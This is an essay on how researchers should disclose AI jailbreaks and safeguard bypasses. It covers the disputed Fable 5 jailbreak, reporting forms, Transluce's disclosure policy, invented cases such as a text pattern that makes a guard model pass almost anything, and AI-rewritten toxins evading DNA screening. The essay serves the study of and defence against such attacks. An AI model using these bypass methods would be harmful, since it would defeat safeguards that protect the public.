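Outsiders had little evidence for judging claims that Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that nobody independent could confirm either account because the full technical record was not public. Later that month, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, simply stated that people had bypassed the model's restrictions on cyberattacks. The US government's evidence about a Fable 5 bypass was no easier to check. Anthropic showed the unpublished report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who judged that it described "the model working as intended", according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison quoted. Her opinion is informed, but readers could not check it against the report.

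If Pliny had published the exact prompts, the settings and the complete answers, other people could have repeated the test and seen which model was replying. They would have had to do so quickly, because a developer can change a hosted safeguard at any time, and a failed attempt a week later would prove little. In the longer term, Hall and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work by Basin and Capkun, published attacks show what a system can really guarantee and which mistakes other designers should avoid. This seems to be the best argument for releasing a jailbreak in full, since a summary cannot be tested. But a handful of independent testers with the full record could have settled most of the dispute over Fable 5 without a public release.

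### A published bypass works for everyone

The most serious objection to full disclosure is that anyone can use a published bypass until the developer fixes it. The security firm Securosis sees good reasons for full disclosure, but insists in *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* that supporters must admit it helps attackers. With ready-made hacking tools, attackers could turn a published software flaw into an attack within hours or days, but they can copy a jailbreak prompt in seconds.

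Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects the objection to publishing everything. One of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even if what it does hasn't changed. Assessors can raise the rating further if a fix is unlikely soon, and the history of Inception suggests that fixes can take a long time.

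Defenders of publication reply that attackers often have the bypass already. Some evidence suggests that skilled people find their own. 0DIN reports in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had 11 working bypasses on the day Fable 5 came out, though it runs a bug bounty for AI models and so has an interest in the subject. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Criminals find bypasses too. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

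None of this shows that unskilled attackers can do the same, or that criminals already have the particular bypass a researcher is about to post. 0DIN's own figures also weaken the reply, since its count of working bypasses fell from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive Anthropic releases. One more published bypass changes little when 130 already work, but it may be the only one most attackers ever get when just 11 work and each takes an expert to find.

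## The case for telling the developer first

Supporters of coordinated disclosure want the developer to hear about a jailbreak first, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) makes this case for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They also think companies have made private reporting so unattractive that many people post their jailbreaks publicly instead.

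Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to organise private reporting that follow roughly the same sequence. The researcher files a report, and the developer reproduces the flaw and grades its severity. During an embargo, other affected developers hear about the flaw and engineers work on a fix. Somebody then tests the fix, and the researcher publishes. The proposals differ mainly over how much of this process the developer should control.

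### Filing the report

Researchers can tell the developer first only if the developer has a channel for reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no such channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google relied on in-product feedback tools, such as a thumbs-down button. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak, as opposed to one bad answer.

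*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers and a body to share reports across the industry. Its 34 authors come from software security, machine learning, law and other fields. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary by Longpre and Appel, describes the form. The researcher names the system, gives the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw and says which of the developer's policies it violates. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researcher should also say how often the bad output appears. A prompt that works once in 200 attempts may call for a different response from one that works every time.

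Some of the same people then built a reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that one of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Most systems had researchers identify the model only by name, but a developer trying to reproduce a flaw in Claude, for instance, also needs to know the version, the mode, and whether the researcher used the website or another company's product. FLARE-AI requires six answers and has up to 30 questions, but shows only those that fit the case. One of the first is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool refers the researcher to the authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing such images even as evidence can be a crime.

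### Reproducing and grading the flaw

A developer who receives the report has to decide whether it describes a flaw. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, an early attempt to adapt software disclosure to AI, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that everyone expects machine-learning models to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email is working normally, so a report about that email is of little use, but a report that explains an easy way to get past the filter is valuable.

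They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer sets out that intent and scope in a model card, which describes what the system is for and its known limits. The researcher submits example inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks that the examples show what the researcher claims, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. It can also reject a report because the examples are unrepresentative. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential company data without necessarily showing it to the researcher.

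This definition suits companies that release a bare model for others to build on, since they can say on the card that it has no protections. But a developer who promises less also has fewer flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues partly deal with this through a "common use" clause, which brings widespread uses of a general-purpose model into scope even if its developer never planned for them. The definition fits blocklists badly, since a list that works as intended is a flaw only if its developer promised something different on the card.

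How to grade the severity of a jailbreak is a separate dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often against criteria that outsiders cannot see, and have a motive to understate their severity because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They want each developer to publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in, say, biosecurity to tell whether a jailbreak is severe. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals. The company could still overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Cattell and colleagues go further on the narrower question of whether a flaw exists by letting their panel overrule the company.

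British officials were more cautious. In September 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute published a post called *From bugs to bypasses*, which considered paid and unpaid programmes for reporting ways around safeguards. Professional Security reports that the advice drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies broadly supported such programmes but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. The agencies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, and to deal with the weaknesses they could find themselves before inviting outsiders. They left open how public the programmes should be, and how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used. The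 warning about workload looks sound, given how many AI-assisted reports open-source maintainers now face.

### The embargo and the other developers

None of the general proposals sets a fixed length for the embargo. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Google researchers who told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT and published after 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for a limited period that allows reasonable time for a fix. Longpre and Appel propose a new body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to set the period for sensitive flaws and help handle requests for more time.

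The same center would pass reports to everyone who might need to act, including other model developers, the platforms that host models and the businesses that build on them. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but when Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems for FLARE-AI, they found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. Researchers therefore have to contact each organisation themselves, and filling in forms for a dozen of them may take a day or more (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

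FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is meant to reduce that work to one form. The software suggests recipients based on the report, and the researcher chooses among them. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports this way. Researchers can send reports to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software disclosures. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also publish a note and give the flaw a number in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI leaves the grading and the deadline to the recipient. It does not keep a central store of reports, partly because a database of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers.

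Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports against criteria written with input from all the leading developers, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from money the developers had contributed, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its flaws.

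A developer could then no longer decide whether its competitors heard about a shared flaw. But the clearinghouse would hold the kind of collection that the makers of FLARE-AI chose not to keep, and each extra recipient of a notice could leak it. It would also need money and cooperation from the companies it graded. Extending CERT/CC's work is probably easier than founding a new organisation, although judging whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous takes specialists that a software security centre may not have.

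### Fixing, retesting and publishing

An embargo is worth having only if the developer can use it to fix something. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. If Google is right, an embargo mostly postpones public knowledge of a problem that will still exist when the embargo ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Each view may well be right for some jailbreaks. Anthropic retrained its biology guard model within weeks, while the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude long after it became public.

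Somebody has to check that a fix works and keeps working. Cattell and colleagues propose storing the examples from each accepted report and running them automatically against later versions of the model, since a flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next. However, a developer can pass this test by training the model to refuse just those examples. The researcher can guard against this by keeping some back. Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts that exploit the same weakness and gives the developer 80. If the repaired model refuses all 80 but still answers most of the other 20, the developer has blocked the examples without fixing the weakness.

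When an embargo on an ordinary software flaw ends, the published report usually includes the technical details. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work only at a high level, and would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential even after a fix. Both are critics of the companies, so this is a considerable concession to secrecy. The confidentiality makes sense if variants of an old prompt may still work, but it would prevent most readers from ever testing the researchers' claims.

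MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, had to decide what to publish when there was no central fix to wait for. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that known jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. They published an overall grade for each model and combined results for each type of harm. They withheld the attack prompts, the code and the names of the techniques, which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine under controlled conditions. They think developers should learn in general terms how their model failed, but not see the exact test prompts, because developers could train against those without making the model more robust.

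Maple and colleagues based these decisions on how severe a weakness is, how easily it transfers to other models, how far attackers could scale it up, and whether anyone can patch it. They treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They also held back each model's results for individual types of harm because they could not yet state a proper margin of error. The result is tiered access with no end date for the restrictions. This seems right for a benchmark, which loses its value once developers have seen the questions. But it is a poor model for a single report to a developer, who needs the working prompts to reproduce the flaw.

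### Transluce's test for advance notice

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is one of the more precise sets of rules. The policy, dated 27 August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Transluce generally tells developers about vulnerabilities before it tells the public, and it handles behavioural flaws case by case.

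To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and meet three conditions. It must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. And it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Traditional security holes generally qualify. Transluce expects only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to qualify, namely those connected with especially serious dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and those broad enough to be used for such purposes, such as universal jailbreaks.

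Most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards count as behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, manipulating them, or producing hate speech. When deciding whether to warn the developer before publishing, Transluce considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Customers who know that a chatbot handles mental-health conversations badly can choose another one, and this knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

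Transluce will generally publish security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems within 60 days of telling the developer. The two sides can agree on a later date if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also tell other developers whose systems could share the flaw, and other platforms that host the affected system.

These rules have several exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may hold back some attack prompts to test the fix, and it may remove sensitive personal information. It may give no advance notice to a company that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. A confidentiality agreement that Transluce signed to get special access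 to a system may also prevent it from following the policy, in which case it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

The third test seems to conflict with the policy's own example. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but if Google's view of jailbreaks is correct, many of them have no specific fix. Under a strict reading, a very dangerous jailbreak without such a fix would count as a behavioural flaw, with no promise of advance notice. Transluce presumably does not intend this, and the exception for harmful information would still let it withhold the method. A simpler rule would require notice whenever the developer could act usefully on it, such as by temporarily blocking more requests or watching for attempts.

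Transluce designed the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, issued the standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. As Transluce describes it, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during evaluations. Developers can then know the rules before an evaluation starts. SecureBio, another forum member, which tests models for biological risks, says that under AEF-1 it withholds hazardous biological details, states whether the omissions affect its conclusions, and gives developers no power to remove unfavourable results.

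### Four finds under the policy

The policy produces quite different results for different parts of a safeguard, as four invented cases can show.

In the first, a researcher decodes the hidden blocklist in a company's image generator and finds that it contains a few hundred ordinary words. The list fails the test for a security vulnerability, because it works as the company intended, which makes it hard to call a widely agreed defect, and because knowing the words gives an attacker little help. Transluce could treat the choice of words as a behavioural flaw, if it is a flaw at all, and would then ask whether secrecy helps the public. It probably doesn't, since businesses that use the generator would benefit from knowing what it blocks, and the company could change the list just as easily after publication. The researcher could reasonably publish at once, and might send the company a copy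 out of courtesy. However, the researcher should remove any names of private people and withhold any obscure term that would point a reader towards a weapon.

The second find is a cyber bypass, a prompt that gets a hosted model to write attack code for one kind of software flaw but nothing else. Cyberattacks are among the dangers Transluce takes most seriously, so the result depends mainly on how much the code helps attackers. If free tools already produce the same code, the bypass gives them no meaningful help and counts as a behavioural flaw. If the model has written a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, the bypass passes the second part of the test. It probably passes the third as well, because the developer can train its guard model on examples of the prompt. Transluce would then tell the developer and normally publish within 60 days.

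The researcher in this case has found both a bypass, which the developer can fix, and a software flaw in the model's answer, which only the software's maintainer can fix. Transluce's policy covers flaws in AI systems, so the researcher would have to report the software flaw separately, under the ordinary rules for software. Publishing the bypass with its original output on day 60 could expose the software's users if the maintainer was still working on a patch. If the model is Fable 5, researchers already have a fairly open way to report the bypass. Anthropic accepts cyber jailbreaks for that model from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets people report the same jailbreak to other companies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note with approval.

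The third find, a universal jailbreak, is the case the policy covers most explicitly. Suppose that Transluce finds one on 1 December that works on three companies' chatbots. It tells the first company the same day, with enough prompts to reproduce the problem, and keeps some back for testing. The policy allows Transluce to tell the other two as well but doesn't require it, so somebody has to decide to do it. There is a good reason to tell all three together, because if the first company fixes the jailbreak and mentions it in public, attackers may try it on the other two. Unless they agree on an extension, Transluce would publish by 30 January. It would probably describe the affected products and the general weakness, and leave out the prompts if they still worked anywhere.

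Under the provision for uncooperative companies, if one of the three has no safe harbour for researchers, Transluce may publish without warning it. This is a fair way to encourage better policies when the flaw is something like flattery. But with a universal jailbreak, the lack of warning could harm strangers who had no say in the company's legal terms. The policy allows Transluce to withhold notice but doesn't require it, and it would be wise to give notice in that case.

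The fourth find is a flaw in an open-weight guard model, which hundreds of businesses have downloaded to check what their chatbots say. Adding a certain pattern of text makes it pass almost anything. Transluce singles out open-weight models as a reason for withholding details, because nobody can recall the copies. But a business that runs a guard model wants it to work, so it has every reason to update, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight chatbot to misuse it will never install a safer version.

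The find therefore resembles an ordinary software flaw. The guard model's publisher can release a corrected version, and Transluce can warn both the publisher and the platforms that distribute the model. Only a public announcement can reach all the businesses that use it. The best course is probably to stay quiet until the corrected version is ready or the 60 days run out, and then announce clearly which versions are unsafe without revealing the pattern. Attackers can compare the old and new versions on their own machines, so the pattern may not stay secret for long. If the publisher has abandoned the model, no fix will come, which is a good reason to warn businesses soon so they can switch to another one.

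### Whether a deadline keeps companies from burying reports

Critics of private reporting say that it lets companies suppress what they learn. Longpre gives them some support in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). He says that people either email flaws to a developer and hear nothing more, or denounce the company on social media, and that neither ensures a fix. Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, which develops Grok, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew of the danger, and someone harmed later could use that record to show negligence.

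The usual reply is that a fixed deadline takes the decision to publish away from the company. If the researcher will publish after 60 days regardless, ignoring the report only wastes the time available for a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to CERT/CC, whose system prevents vendors from suppressing a finding indefinitely. Project Zero's record also suggests that companies respond to deadlines.

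In practice the reply holds only for researchers who are free and willing to publish. People who join OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks sign agreements that forbid publication without the company's consent, so no deadline applies to them. Such an agreement can also override Transluce's own 60-day limit. Even researchers who are free to publish may hesitate. Anthropic has been slow to enforce its own deadlines for software flaws, and an evaluator may find enforcement harder still, because it can depend heavily on the company it is testing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. His criticism concerns favourable verdicts, but the same hope could make an evaluator generous with extensions.

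A deadline is also least convincing for the most dangerous flaws. If a jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons still works after the 60 days, no responsible researcher would publish the method, and Transluce's exception for harmful information allows them to keep it private. The company knows this from the start, so the threat to publish puts less pressure on it than it would over a minor flaw.

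The researcher can still announce that the jailbreak exists, when the company heard about it and that it remains unfixed. The company might dismiss the announcement as theoretical, as software companies once did, because nobody else could test the jailbreak. That would be harder if an independent body had reproduced the jailbreak and confirmed the date of the report. This is a stronger argument for a clearinghouse than the convenience of a single form, and it applies most to jailbreaks whose details should stay private.

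## The case for withholding

If a jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons still works when an embargo ends, publishing the method then would be about as harmful as publishing it on the first day. Supporters of withholding say the researcher should withhold such a method for as long as it remains dangerous, even if that means never publishing it. Their argument is strongest when the damage would be grave, no fix is near, and few people could find the flaw on their own.

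Withholding is justified only when the damage would be grave, because publication is irreversible. A researcher who is too secretive about a minor jailbreak can publish it next month, but one who publishes a working route to a pathogen can't take it back. If a fix is near, coordinated disclosure is enough, because the researcher only has to wait for the fix. If attackers can easily find the flaw themselves, secrecy does little except keep defenders ignorant. For example, if nine of the ten groups that want to misuse a flaw can already find it, withholding it stops only one of them.

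Few jailbreaks are likely to meet all these conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. If so, a long wait for a fix is mainly a problem with open-weight models. Developers also can't start fixing a flaw until they hear about it, so the argument for withholding a method from the public is much stronger than the argument for withholding it from the developer.

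### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorted such hazards partly by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is hazardous data. The general idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb was hazardous even without a blueprint. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be hazardous, because it helps malicious people see which ones are worth their time.

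These distinctions help a researcher decide what to cut from a report about a safeguard. A working jailbreak prompt and the harmful answer it produces are both data. A general explanation of why the prompt works is an idea, which an attacker would still have to turn into a prompt. Announcing that one company's guard model is unusually weak mostly directs attackers' attention to it. A researcher may have good reason to publish the idea but withhold the data.

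Calling something an information hazard doesn't justify keeping it secret, though. The term only means that a risk exists, and almost any useful fact about a safeguard carries some risk. The researcher still has to estimate how much the information would add to what attackers already know, and what defenders would lose without it. Bostrom classified information hazards without proposing a policy of secrecy, and allowed that a commitment to nearly unlimited free inquiry might still be best. The term is also easy to abuse, since a company embarrassed by a report about its guard model has a motive to call the report hazardous.

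### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening

The best-documented case of withholding involves a safeguard outside the AI system. A biologist who wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to screen the order for similarities to known toxins and dangerous viruses. AI tools for protein design can weaken this check by rewriting a toxin's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, in a way meant to preserve the protein's shape, which largely determines what it does.

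While preparing a case study for a biosecurity workshop in autumn 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used open-source tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of ricin, a plant poison. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they asked two major DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test whether their screening would catch the new versions. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025) reports that up to 100% got through. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 rewritten versions of a toxin through it, and it flagged almost none. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a White House biosecurity official read the draft at the workshop and told Horvitz,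 "You probably don't want to distribute this."

The team kept the finding confidential, following a procedure borrowed from software security. It told a few trusted contacts, including government officials and people who could improve the screening. In deciding who else could safely know, Beal and his colleagues reasoned that anyone with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already so close to the discovery that keeping it from them would achieve little.

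Wittmann recalled on Microsoft's research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch that recognises rewritten ricin might miss other rewritten toxins, so for a much larger test the team generated 76,080 sequences from 72 natural proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and sent them to four developers of screening software. In July 2024 the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the weakness and where to get updated software. A preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

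Before the patches, the programs flagged nearly all the natural proteins, but their results on the rewritten ones varied widely. Some flagged hardly any of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patched programs caught an average of 97% of the sequences that computer predictions rated more likely to behave like the original protein. That average excludes the rest of the 76,080 sequences. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the sequences, caught or missed, would have been poisonous.

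Later work has been fairly reassuring about the patches. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a rewritten toxin in short pieces. Two of the four programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. They also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that the design tools tested may not yet be able to make a working protein that gets past patched software. They still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the design tools improve.

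This case only partly meets the conditions for withholding. The possible damage was grave, but a first fix took days, and many specialists could have found the weakness with free software. Until July 2024 the team practised coordinated disclosure, and did it well. It also published the general idea and indefinitely withheld only a body of data. There was reason to restrict the data even after the patches, because the updated programs still missed about 3% of the most likely sequences, and a ready-made list of those would be useful to an attacker. Screening is also voluntary, and AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that some firms sell benchtop equipment that lets a laboratory bypass the DNA suppliers altogether.

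### Who controls the toxin data

The team asked government agencies and biosecurity experts what to publish and got contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should ever share such information because misuse could be catastrophic, while others thought people needed it to build defences. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, said on the podcast that the team asked of each item whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was for someone using the open-source tools. This test let the team publish more than it had in the preprint.

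The team restricted three kinds of material: the rewritten sequences, the record of which ones the software had flagged, and the code for generating and testing sequences. The sequences would save an attacker some work. The team considered them more dangerous when combined with the record, which is in effect a list of what gets through.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since replication by malicious people was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". The compromise was tiered access through IBBIS. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms, while rejected applicants receive the reasons and can contest them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets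 Biology* adds that the material can be released when the risk subsides, or handed to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently.

An ordinary reader of the *Science* paper therefore can't recalculate the detection rates, examine the sequences that the software missed, or rerun the code. A qualified reader can apply to do so, but the non-disclosure terms could make it harder to publicly explain any problems with the results. AIChE describes IBBIS as a neutral third party. It is more neutral than Microsoft, but Alexanian is its technical lead and Microsoft pays for the programme. People from the companies whose software the team tested are co-authors too. None of this casts much doubt on the findings, but an organisation with no part in the study would be better placed to handle requests from critics of the paper.

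The 2026 paper also leaves out which program is which, and labels their makers only as Providers 1 to 4. On 50-nucleotide pieces, the programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Wittmann and colleagues regard this spread as a risk for DNA suppliers choosing among the programs, yet a supplier cannot tell from the paper which one to avoid. Naming the weakest program might help an attacker decide where to order. It would also embarrass the program's maker, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each consideration mattered.

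The arrangement took far longer to design than the patch. Wittmann said the team expanded its paper within about two months, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to release and how. James Diggans, a co-author from Twist Bioscience, pointed out that the AI tools in the study were two years old by then, and would like someone to repeat the test every six months. Other researchers can now copy the access system, so the next case should be faster. But a process that takes a year would be nearly useless for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

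Secrecy also had fewer drawbacks here than it would for most AI safeguards. Only a few dozen organisations needed to act, most of them already in one consortium, and the team could brief them together. Attacks are also rare. Diggans said at a press briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The team could therefore spend ten months on private testing without much fear that someone was meanwhile using the weakness. By contrast, a flaw in a popular guard model may affect hundreds of businesses that nobody can list, and people try to get past such models every day.

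### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

On 24 July 2026 Pliny the Liberator decided to withhold what Pliny described as a universal jailbreak, partly for fear of model bans. The fear was plausible because the US government had made Anthropic disable Fable 5 the month before over a reported jailbreak.

Fear of a ban differs from fear of misuse as a reason to withhold jailbreak prompts, because the harm would come from officials overreacting to the news and would fall on the model's ordinary users. Keeping the prompts private does not remove that danger. Officials can react to the claim alone, and may react more strongly if they cannot examine it and assume the worst. Somebody who mainly feared a ban would do better to report the jailbreak quietly to the developer and announce it once it no longer worked.

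The decision still matters as evidence about norms, because even a prominent practitioner of full disclosure came to think that one finding should stay private. But the public can't learn much from the claim itself. The dispute over Pliny's earlier Fable 5 jailbreak was hard to settle even with screenshots, and a jailbreak with no published record gives outsiders less to judge.

It is also unclear how much withholding the jailbreak protected the public. The UK AI Security Institute had privileged access before release when it quickly broke GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. If other skilled testers can do the same without that access, withholding one jailbreak protects the public only from people who can't find their own. That may still be worthwhile, since there are probably many more unskilled attackers than skilled ones.

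### Papers that leave out the attacks

Many researchers take a middle course and publish a paper without the material that would let a reader repeat the attack. How much protection this gives depends on what else they release. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three leading models and withheld the attack prompts, along with the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks. Owiredu-Ashley promises to release the evaluation code, the conversation logs, the scores and the AI judges' explanations for them, which would let readers check much of the scoring. But the release would also include the model trained to write the attacks. Someone with that model could generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones would give little protection.

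*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) withholds more of its method. It describes 41 patterns of weakness but gives the prompts only in abstracted form, and its tests used harmless content in place of dangerous requests. It names the systems and gives the test dates and scoring rules. A developer can recognise the kind of weakness, and another researcher can design a similar experiment, but neither can rerun the original exactly. Harmless stand-ins are a particularly good idea where they work, because the experiment produces no dangerous output that someone has to guard.

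Readers of such a paper have to trust that the withheld records exist and match the published results. A cryptographic commitment, like the hashes Anthropic publishes for undisclosed software flaws, reduces the trust required. The researcher puts all the records in one archive and prints its hash in the paper, so anyone who later gets access can check that the archive is unchanged.

The researcher can also commit to each record separately, which allows spot checks. Suppose a paper reports 200 successful jailbreaks and prints a hash of each transcript. A critic picks ten at random, and the researcher shows those ten to a trusted reviewer, who checks them against the hashes. If 20 of the 200 were really failures, a sample of ten would include at least one failure about two-thirds of the time, and a sample of 30 would include one about 97% of the time. The researcher should add a long random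 number to each transcript before hashing it, and reveal the number only with the transcript. Otherwise somebody could recover a short or predictable transcript by guessing, as with the words on a hashed blocklist.

A commitment proves only that the records haven't changed since the researcher made it. The researcher could have invented transcripts beforehand, or left out the attempts that failed. The only way to rule this out is for someone outside the research team to repeat the attack, and they need the prompts to do that.

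### Weaknesses in cryptography

A dispute in December 2026 raised the question of whether researchers should look for some flaws at all. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages, and had told the US government. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

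The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's reply, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This seems right. Defenders who know about a restricted finding can still prepare a replacement, whereas stopping the research would keep them from learning about the weakness. Stopping makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it, which is improbable when capable models are spreading quickly.

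### Pressure and outside checking

The main objection to withholding is that permanent secrecy removes the pressure on a developer to fix the flaw, so the developer can postpone the repair indefinitely. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the research, so a researcher who has exaggerated or misunderstood a jailbreak may never find out.

Defenders of tiered access reply that it keeps some of both. The DNA case supports them on checking. *Science*'s reviewers forced the team to make its evidence available to somebody, and Alexanian reported that people working on AI and biology found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained real data. The system is also open to people outside well-known institutions, and applicants without an affiliation can explain why they have none. This matters in AI, where some of the most skilled testers work alone and under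 pseudonyms. Checking by a few approved people is still weaker than checking by everyone, because they may share the assumptions of the committee that approved them and busy experts may never apply.

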